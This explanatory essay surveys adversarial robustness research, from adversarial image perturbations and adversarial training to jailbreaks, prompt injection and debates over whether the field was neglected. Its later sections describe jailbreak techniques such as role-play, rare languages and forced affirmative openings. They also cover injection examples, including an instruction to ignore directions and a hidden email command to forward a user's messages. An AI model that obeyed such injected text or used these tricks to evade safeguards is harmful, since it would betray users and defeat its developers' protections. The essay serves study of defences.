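# How much research went into adversarial robustness, and what it achieved

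## What adversarial robustness is and how effort and results can be measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone designs its inputs to make it fail. It applies to image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" to a picture, as well as to spam and malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots. Ordinary testing measures how often a model errs on typical inputs, but attackers do not pick inputs at random, and a model with excellent average performance can still have failures that almost never occur by chance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

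The same paper says that research on attacks had flourished while progress on defences was slow, and that even on tasks where models were more accurate than people, an attacker could often reduce the models' accuracy to the level of random guessing. People disagree about why robustness fell so far behind capability, and the disagreement is partly about how to count the work and its results.

### Altered images

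Researchers had known since 2004 that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave it readable, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017). The subject became popular only after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar weakness in deep neural networks, the layered models that had recently taken the lead in image recognition. The paper coined the term "adversarial example" for an input altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output.

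For an image *x* and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change *r* that made the network assign that label to *x* + *r*. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich, although a person could hardly tell the images from the originals. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, whereas designed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data.

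*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to an input to add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. The sum then grows by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of input values and *m* is the average magnitude of the weights. With ε = 0.01 and *m* = 0.1, the sum grows by 1 if there are a thousand values and by 100 if there are a hundred thousand. The effect can be large for images because they have so many values.

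The explanation led to a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method, which needs one step instead of a long search:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *J* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model with weights θ is on image *x* with correct label *y*. The gradient of *J* gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases *J*, and the attack moves every value by ε in that direction. The paper's picture of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per value, became the standard illustration of the subject.

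### Threat models and robust accuracy

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Without limits on those changes, an attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon, and no classifier could withstand that. In a white-box setting the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box setting the attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can show the defence to be wrong. Someone who attacks a defence with larger changes than its threat model allows has learned something useful about it but has not broken it.

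The most studied threat model limits the attacker to a norm-bounded perturbation, a change whose measured size stays within a set limit. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub>. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8/255, which allows each value to change by up to eight in either direction, so 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Even this small limit allows the attacker a very large number of variants. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with 17 options for each, the number of permitted variants has about 3,780 digits.

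Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within the threat model. For a classifier *f* and *n* test images *x<sub>i</sub>* with correct labels *y<sub>i</sub>*,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the classifier gives the right label and 0 when it does not. The minimum is the score under the worst permitted change, so an image scores 0 if any permitted change leads to a wrong label. The sum averages these worst-case scores over the test set.

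Suppose a classifier tested on 1,000 images has 95% clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, and 70% robust accuracy. It labels 950 unaltered images correctly, and 700 of those stay correct under every permitted change. The other 300 images consist of 50 that it gets wrong without an attack (leaving an image unaltered is also a permitted change) and 250 that it gets wrong only when attacked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or targets on which an attack works. A report of this test might give it as 26%, which is 250 out of the 950 images initially labeled correctly, or as 30%, which counts all failures among all images. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the denominator can't compare them with other results.

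In practice nobody can check every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, so testers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a better attack next year fools the model on 60 more images, the 70% becomes 64%, though the model has not changed.

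Croce and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, RobustBench, to make such figures comparable. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, each of which runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench and AutoAttack as the standard way to measure robustness. However, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors catch nearly all images that AutoAttack alters at the 8/255 limit, and concluded that such attacks would seldom succeed in practice. This objection questions how realistic the test is, but it does little to defend models that fail it. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that cannot resist small bounded changes will almost certainly not resist an attacker with fewer restrictions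 either.

### Defences and the attacks that test them

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. At each step the developer attacks the current version of the model, then adjusts its weights to give the right labels for the altered images, and repeats the process as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

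$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the permitted set *S*, that makes the loss *L* as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer looks for the weights θ that keep this worst-case loss small on average. For the inner part they used projected gradient descent, which takes many small fast gradient steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

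In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86% to 90%, so the benefit came from training on changes designed to fool the network. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

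A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. In randomized smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a calculable size can overturn it. The certificate is statistical because it rests on a sample of noisy copies. If such a method certified 500 of the 1,000 images in the example above, robust accuracy would be at least 50%, and the attacks would show that it is at most 70%. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), smoothing usually certifies only some of the test inputs and lowers accuracy, while exact verification is too slow for large networks.

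Most defences come without a proof of robustness, so their measured robustness depends on how hard testers try to break them. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must be designed after the defence is complete, and must take account of any later changes to the defence. Defences that scramble or flatten the gradient show why adaptive attacks are needed. Attacks that follow the gradient fail against them, so the defences score well, but the input changes that cause errors still exist and can be found by other search methods. Even defences whose developers have tried adaptive attacks can fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen such defences from leading conferences.

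### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The user may ask the model to play an unscrupulous character, put the request into a rarely used language, or draw a forbidden word with keyboard characters. In prompt injection, a third party diverts the model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. For example, an email might contain instructions for an assistant program to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection.

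These attacks lack most of what makes robust accuracy computable. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why there is no natural limit on the input. With images, the limit keeps the correct answer fixed, because a classifier that changes its answer when a picture of a cat is turned into a picture of a dog has not made a mistake. A language model should withhold instructions for a weapon whatever the user types, so any text is a legitimate attack. There is also no list of correct labels, so someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful, and researchers usually give the job to another language model. Such judges often count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is useless, and they can be attacked themselves. Non-expert human judges also struggle to say whether bomb-making instructions would work.

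Prompt injection is somewhat easier to score, because a test can record whether the assistant sent the email. Finding the worst case is hard for both, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. For image classifiers, automated searches found the stronger attacks.

The older kind of attack still works. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models and a basic technique to make subtle changes to images, then showed the images to commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attempts to disguise a person's identity or get sexual imagery past a filter succeeded in 22% to 100% of cases, depending on the test and the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect against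 these attacks, because the model breaks no rule when it misperceives an image and answers honestly about what it perceived.

### Measures of effort and of results

Three measures of effort and three of results recur in arguments about the field.

| Measure | What it counts | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Publications on attacks and defences | A minor variation counts as much as a breakthrough |
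| Researchers | People working on the subject | The total depends on whether the author of a single paper counts |
| Money | Grants, salaries and computing | Company budgets seldom separate robustness from other work |
| Robust accuracy | Test inputs that survive attack | It covers only changes within the chosen limit |
| Attack success rate | Attempts, or targets, on which an attack works | It depends on the judge and on the number of tries |
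| Cost or time to break | Money or hours spent before an attack works | It reflects the testers' skill, and one published recipe can cut it sharply |

Papers are the easiest of these to count. The best-known list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, though Carlini (2018), who maintained it, calls it unfiltered.

For language models, the number of attempts matters a good deal. If each jailbreak attempt works 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Evaluators could therefore report a success rate of 1% per attempt or 63% per target for the same safeguards (everything a developer puts between a user and harmful output, from refusal training to account monitoring). Measuring the effort needed to break the safeguards avoids that ambiguity and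 is closer to what a real attacker cares about. But if testers fail to break them, that shows only what those testers could do in the time they had, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

### Two meanings of neglect and four explanations

A problem can be neglected in absolute or relative terms. It is neglected in absolute terms if it gets too little work for anyone to expect results, as when a handful of people study it in their spare time. It is neglected in relative terms if it gets little work compared with its difficulty or with capability research, which makes models more able. A field with thousands of papers could hardly be neglected in absolute terms, but it might be in relative terms if capability research had grown many times faster.

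Research effort on adversarial robustness can be compared with effort on capabilities by counting the same things for both. Comparing effort with the difficulty of the problem is harder, because nobody knows how much work an unsolved problem needs. If that comparison is used loosely, every unsolved problem counts as neglected, and neglect no longer explains why a problem is unsolved.

People give four accounts of the lag. The first is neglect, meaning that too few people and too little money went into robustness, especially compared with capability. The second is that the effort was large but the problem was too hard. The third is that the effort was large but misdirected towards artificial problems, such as tiny pixel changes, and defences that nobody had tested properly. The fourth, which is more hopeful, is that the lag is now shrinking because developers' safeguards have begun to make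 jailbreaks slower and more expensive to find.

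## The view that robustness was neglected

People who blame neglect for the lag make three claims. The first is that researchers did little safety work of any kind compared with their work on capabilities. The second is that companies deployed models without preparing for attacks. The third is that hardly anyone worked on jailbreaks and prompt injection, the attacks that matter most for language models, until those models were in wide use. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each gives a different reason to expect that more effort would help.

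### Safety as a small share of AI research

The figure behind the claim about researchers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a group at Georgetown University that tracks scientific publishing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of all AI research. ETO counted anything broadly related to safety or security, so a stricter definition would give a smaller share. The yearly number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but the rest of AI research also grew, and safety remained a small share of the total.

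A small share suggests only relative neglect. Semafor, a news outlet, included a counterargument in its report on ETO's first count. People who think the risks of AI are overblown argued that 30,000 safety papers in five years is a lot for such a young technology, and doubted that anyone wrote much about car safety before the Model T went on sale. ETO's count also leaves out unpublished research, and companies would say that they build safety into their ordinary work.

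*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explained why a shortage of early work might do lasting damage. It cited a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The designers of the internet gave no thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. It also takes time to find out whether a safety method works. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four colour theorem for years before someone found the flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect the market to fill the gap, because companies compete on cost and speed. Their example was Boeing, whose shortcuts on the 737 MAX led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

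On adversarial robustness, they wrote that defences were lagging behind attacks and that the field needed much more research. They wanted researchers to look beyond small, invisible changes to images. For example, the author of a malicious program does not care whether it resembles a harmless one, as long as the detector misses it. Someone who wants to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture. They also asked for work on attacks that the defender has not seen, and on attackers in a black-box setting.

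Some of the people most worried about AI may not have worked on robustness because they expected it to improve without their help. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the safety community had often assumed that systems would naturally become robust as they grew more capable and general. FAR.AI gave the counterexample of AlphaZero-style game-playing systems, which play far better than any person but still proved highly vulnerable to attack.

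If a shortage of researchers held robustness back, it should improve as safety research grows, and the safety problems that got the most work should be furthest along. But models were also becoming more capable over the same years, and that might have caused any improvement instead. Hendrycks and a co-author judged in a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum that general progress in AI barely helps with adversarial robustness. If they were right, most of any improvement would be due to work on robustness itself.

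### What companies did about attacks

The earliest systematic evidence about company practice is from a Microsoft team. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than a thousand employees, and 22 worked in fields where security matters a great deal, such as banking, healthcare and cybersecurity.

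All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28 as lacking the right tools, apparently because it counts three government bodies that did not answer properly.) One security analyst, whose daily worries were phishing and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that software libraries from Google or Facebook had protection built in, and some organisations left security to the cloud provider that ran their models. Asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose the poisoning of training data and two chose adversarial examples.

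The sample left out startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. Since it leaned towards security-conscious organisations with mature machine learning, it probably made industry look better prepared than it was.

Whether this was neglect depends on how much danger the companies faced. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, concedes that many of the attacks academics study can be criticised as artificial. It also cites 15 interviews that found evidence of attacks on AI systems in the wild, but only rudimentary ones. A bank that fights phishing every day and has never seen an adversarial example is not being careless when it deals with phishing first. This defence was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because companies now let models read email and browse the web.

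More recent surveys differ on how widely organisations have adopted AI security practices. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) reports that only 24% of British businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had security practices to manage its risks.

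Differences between the samples explain at least part of the gap. The World Economic Forum's 804 respondents included 316 chief information security officers, whose employers take security seriously enough to have one. DSIT surveyed a representative sample of businesses, including very small ones, and its figure covers firms that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet. Neither figure is specifically about adversarial attacks. A firm could answer yes to either question because it checks where a chatbot stores customer data, and data leaks were the most common worry about generative AI among the Forum's respondents.

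The closest recent repeat of the Microsoft interviews is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not significantly with a background in machine learning. The sample is too small to settle anything, though the result is consistent with findings from 2020 that the people who built models seldom worried about attacks on them.

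These surveys mainly cover organisations that use AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers the companies that sell it. It examined the public documentation of 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It found defences against prompt injection for seven of them. It found no results of internal safety tests for 25, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents tended to make protections optional, whereas customers in 2020 had expected the provider to take care of security.

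A lack of documents does not prove that a developer did no safety work. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments on their findings. Perplexity, for example, had published research on reducing prompt injection, although the index has no safety evaluation for its browser agent, Comet. Security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet during 2025.

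The claim about companies is the most testable of the three. If useful defences exist and companies have merely failed to adopt them, careful developers' systems should be clearly harder to break than those of careless developers. If attackers can break both with about the same effort, carelessness cannot be the main problem. The comparison needs some caution, because the most thorough safety reporting in the index came from the largest AI companies, which also have more money and better models.

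### Attacks on language models that came after the products

OpenAI opened GPT-3, the language model from which it later developed ChatGPT, to outside developers in June 2020. More than two years later, on 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of a simple trick. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 followed it. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was amused at first but concerned by the end of that week. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to stop older attacks such as SQL injection, in which an intruder enters database commands into a web form, but had no idea how to stop prompt injection reliably. He wanted to be sure he could before he released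 any software built on such models.

Perez and Ribeiro published one of the early academic papers on prompt injection about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It covered goal hijacking, which makes a model drop its task and print a phrase of the attacker's choice, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its developer's instructions. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), a literature survey, describes research on malicious users of language models as scarce at that point. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which presents a study done in 2022, reports that developers had not yet tried using human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's replies, to train models against prompt injection. OpenAI had already used such feedback to create ChatGPT.

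Research on indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through web pages or other outside material, came next. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) credits it to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. Academic work on jailbreaks also followed discoveries by the public. Users had already found plenty of jailbreaks by the time *Jailbroken* came out in July 2023, and the paper set out to explain why they worked.

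It proposed two causes. The first is that developers train a model towards several goals that can conflict. For example, an attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely!" The instruction looks harmless, and the model has been trained not to refuse harmless instructions, but after that opening it is unlikely to refuse. The second is that a model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to process a harmful request in an unusual form that it hasn't learned to refuse.

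How late this work came depends on which product one measures from. Prompt injection had a name eleven weeks before ChatGPT was released, so some people had noticed the problem before the public had chatbots. Measured from GPT-3, the delay was 27 months. Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody can study how to get around a model's refusals before there are models trained to refuse. But researchers could have prepared for unfamiliar attacks in general, as Hendrycks and colleagues had urged a year before Goodside's examples.

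Prompt injection was no longer a new attack in 2025, but public information about defences still arrived late. After OpenAI launched its browser ChatGPT Atlas that October, Willison complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the announcement contained little about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to a July document about an earlier feature. OpenAI's security chief gave a fuller account on Twitter after the launch. OpenAI may well have worked on defences beforehand, but people deciding whether to install the browser on the first day could not have judged that work.

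If a late start explains poor robustness, progress should have been delayed and then caught up. Language models should have been easy to jailbreak in 2023 and harder in each later year, as researchers and developers turned to the problem. Defenses for image classifiers should have progressed further, because researchers had been attacking and defending these models since 2013. Each year of serious work on jailbreaks without improvement would weaken this explanation.

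### The least neglected safety problem

The main reply to the neglect view is that adversarial examples were among the most studied problems in AI safety. The paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues called for more work on them also supports this reply. They rated twelve safety problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, each on a three-point scale. Only adversarial robustness received the lowest score for neglectedness, which they reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Hendrycks and his co-author kept that score in their later post, noting that one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection, the problem of spotting unusual inputs, had little more than 1,000.

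This most weakens the claim about researchers. Safety may be a small part of AI research, but if robustness takes up a large part of safety, ETO's percentage is little evidence of how much work went into robustness. The amount of work also makes it harder to blame the poor results on neglect. According to the post, progress was slow, and no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple collection of handwritten digits. But the post also describes progress on anomaly detection as even slower, possibly because fewer people worked on it, which gives the neglect view some support.

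The reply hardly weakens the claim about companies, because thousands of papers do not protect anyone if the people who deploy models have not read them. Kumar and colleagues themselves described the scholarship as booming in 2020, when few of the organisations they interviewed knew much about it.

The reply only partly addresses the timing of work on language models. Hendrycks and colleagues added that robustness to unforeseen attackers was still "fairly neglected", although the wider subject was popular. The later post pointed out that researchers rarely studied large systems, because academics lacked the computing power, and that little knowledge seemed to pass between work on images and work on text. A researcher could therefore spend years in this crowded field without attacking a model like ChatGPT.

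## The view that a large effort met a problem too hard for it

A crowded field can also achieve little because its problem is very hard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of considerable effort left even the "toy" problem of small, bounded changes to images largely unsolved. The field has since moved on to language models, where they think the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken many published defences themselves.

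The paper came out in February 2025. When it appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, its title had changed to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, shifting the focus from difficulty to results. The abstract changed much less. In the 2025 version, Rando and colleagues cautioned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". In the ICML version, they wrote that the work "may be failing" to do so, which turned a warning about the future into a hedged judgement on the present. The new title makes a stronger claim than the 2025 text, where they accepted that newer models may in general be harder to attack than older ones.

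### From altered images to jailbreaks

Jailbreaks lack the fixed limits and correct labels that make attacks on image classifiers easy to score. Researchers at first decided whether a jailbreak had worked by searching replies for set phrases. Language models now usually judge the replies, but they have no formal definition of harm to apply.

Researchers have no common standard for which attacks count. Some let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it, as well as type anything. This would be pointless with a classifier, because the attacker could simply train it to give wrong answers, but it makes sense for a chatbot, because someone who wants instructions for a bomb does not mind damaging the chatbot's other abilities. Other attacks produce harmful output without helping the attacker. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gains nothing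 from the reply.

Vague goals also make attacks hard to automate. No loss function measures whether a reply is "harmful", so researchers instead search for words that make the model likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, I can help you with that". These searches are hardly more efficient than random guessing and usually produce gibberish. People find stronger attacks, which rely on invented characters, long conversations and ordinary persuasion.

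This also makes defence harder. Adversarial training works on image classifiers because a program can generate a strong new attack at every step. A developer who depends on people to find the strongest jailbreaks can train only against the ones those people have already found. Developers can also disturb the model's internal signals during training, screen its inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, or alter prompts at random. None of these methods offers a guarantee like a certified defence's, and the first tests of some of them overestimated their robustness.

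Evaluation adds its own errors. Suppose a defence blocks every reply that a certain language model classifies as harmful, and its developer uses the same model to judge the results. The defence gets a perfect score however many harmful replies the model misses. A chatbot can also get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. A classifier that gave every input the same label would immediately lose accuracy, but no single number measures how useful a chatbot still is. Developers also change commercial models without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in June, outsiders cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or the developer has blocked that one attack.

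Rando and colleagues find many of the same obstacles in five other areas, including prompt injection. Much of their pessimism rests on the comparison with images. According to *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by FAR.AI, researchers wrote "hundreds and thousands of papers" on defending image classifiers. Testing those defences was relatively simple because there was basically one way to attack them, by following the gradient. If so much work could not solve a well-defined problem that was easy to test, similar work on a vague one is unlikely to succeed. This argument does not explain why the image problem was so hard.

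### Too few examples to learn from

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, offered an answer. A collection of images that is large enough to teach a network ordinary accuracy may be too small to teach it robustness. They proved this for an artificial task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, in which each data point is a list of *d* numbers:

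$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

Here θ is the centre of the positive class, and −θ is the centre of the negative class. The random noise *g* follows a normal distribution, and σ sets its strength. The length of θ is √*d*, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. σ can be as large as a constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, so when *d* is large, the noise in each entry can be much larger than the signal.

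One labelled example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier multiplies each number in a new point by the matching number in the example and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, it gives the new point the same label as the example; otherwise, it gives the opposite label. The signals all push the sum in the right direction and together contribute about *d*, while the noise pushes in both directions and mostly cancels out.

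An attacker who can shift every number by up to ε does not have to rely on chance. The classifier has copied the noise in its one example along with the signal, so it gives many entries far too much weight, and the attacker can push on all of them in the harmful direction. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in the weights by √*n*. The damage that the attacker can do through this noise is then about *d*εσ/√*n*, which is smaller than the signal *d* once *n* exceeds ε²σ². Since σ² grows with √*d*, so does the number of examples needed:

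$$n \approx \text{constant} \times \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so √*d* is about 55. This result covers changes of up to ε = 1/4, and at that limit ε²√*d* is about 3.5. If every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and σ is 4.5, a classifier built from one example gets more than 99% of new points right, but only about 58% under attack. With four examples, it gets about 99% right even under attack. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, ε²√*d* rises to 24.

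Schmidt and colleagues also proved that a better learning method could not remove the need for more data. With fewer examples than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d*, any method does little better under attack than a coin toss. They wrote that "no amount of algorithmic ingenuity is able to overcome this limitation". If real images behave similarly, researchers could write thousands of papers on training methods and gain little robustness because they would still have too little data.

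The artificial task is too simple to predict how many photographs a real network needs, but experiments gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, an adversarially trained network was large enough to learn to classify its training images correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack.

Some kinds of data require fewer examples for robustness. If every number in a data point is +1 or −1, a classifier can round each altered number back to the nearer of the two. This undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Black-and-white images of handwritten digits are close to this case, and a similar rounding step gave a network nearly the best robustness then known against moderate changes. The rounding step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

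The extra data may also be easier to obtain than it sounds. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the additional examples in the same artificial task need no labels, because a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest well enough. They also added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the method they had built on. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%.

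Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give more reason for pessimism. They constructed tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but the data needed to learn a robust one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In these tasks, one very small number in each data point reveals the label. If an attacker erases it, the classifier has to work out the label from the larger numbers, which follow an arbitrary rule that it can learn only by memorising cases. On CIFAR-10, doubling the data added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, another 30 points would take 64 times as much data, and probably more, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

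### Whether robustness costs accuracy

More data would not be enough if robustness and accuracy were incompatible. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a task in which they are incompatible. One feature of each input matches the correct label 95% of the time, and the attacker's changes are too small to reverse it. Many other features are only weakly related to the label, but their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker can turn all of these weak features into evidence for the wrong label by shifting each one by twice its average signal.

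A classifier therefore needs the faint features to be very accurate and has to ignore them to be robust. If the reliable feature is right with probability *p*, and the classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% on both measures. Unlike the shortage of examples, this limit would remain even with infinite data.

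Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubted that real images are like this. They compared CIFAR-10 images from different classes and found that even in the most similar pair, at least one pixel value differed by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers are usually allowed to change each value by only about 0.03, which is too little to turn an image from one class into an image from another. They proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are this far apart, and they blamed training methods for the loss of accuracy. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one robust method's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly improved its ordinary accuracy.

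However, an accurate and robust classifier can exist without anyone being able to find it. Yang and colleagues' proof uses the distance from a new image to every possible image of each class, which nobody can measure. Prach and Lampert's artificial tasks have a perfect classifier too, but no method could learn it from a realistic amount of data. Human vision is more convincing evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, since small changes to a picture seldom confuse people. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle clues that people ignore.

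Later experiments suggest that the trade-off depends partly on data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) tested adding unlabelled images to training sets of different sizes. This improved both standard and robust accuracy at every size, compared with ordinary adversarial training.

In practice, robust models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones on such images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were on average about 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs, the gap was about 13 points. Some of the gap comes from the design of the networks rather than from robust training. Across all the robust ImageNet models, accuracy averaged 18 points below that of the best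 ordinary model, but only 9 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related design.

### Objections that Rando and colleagues answer

One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems look harder because researchers have at last turned to real threats. Researchers could have studied a toy version of jailbreaking, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but mostly chose not to. Rando and colleagues reply that a paper demonstrating a clear and immediate danger is useful even if nobody can define harm exactly, but that a paper meant to advance understanding should take a narrow, well-defined problem on which others can measure progress.

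Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than attacks on classifiers. "Guacamole" is the right answer for some images and wrong for a photo of a cat, whereas a chatbot should refuse to give instructions for explosives in every context. But a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Some researchers hope to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal signals before it replies. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for altered images worked until someone designed new attacks against them.

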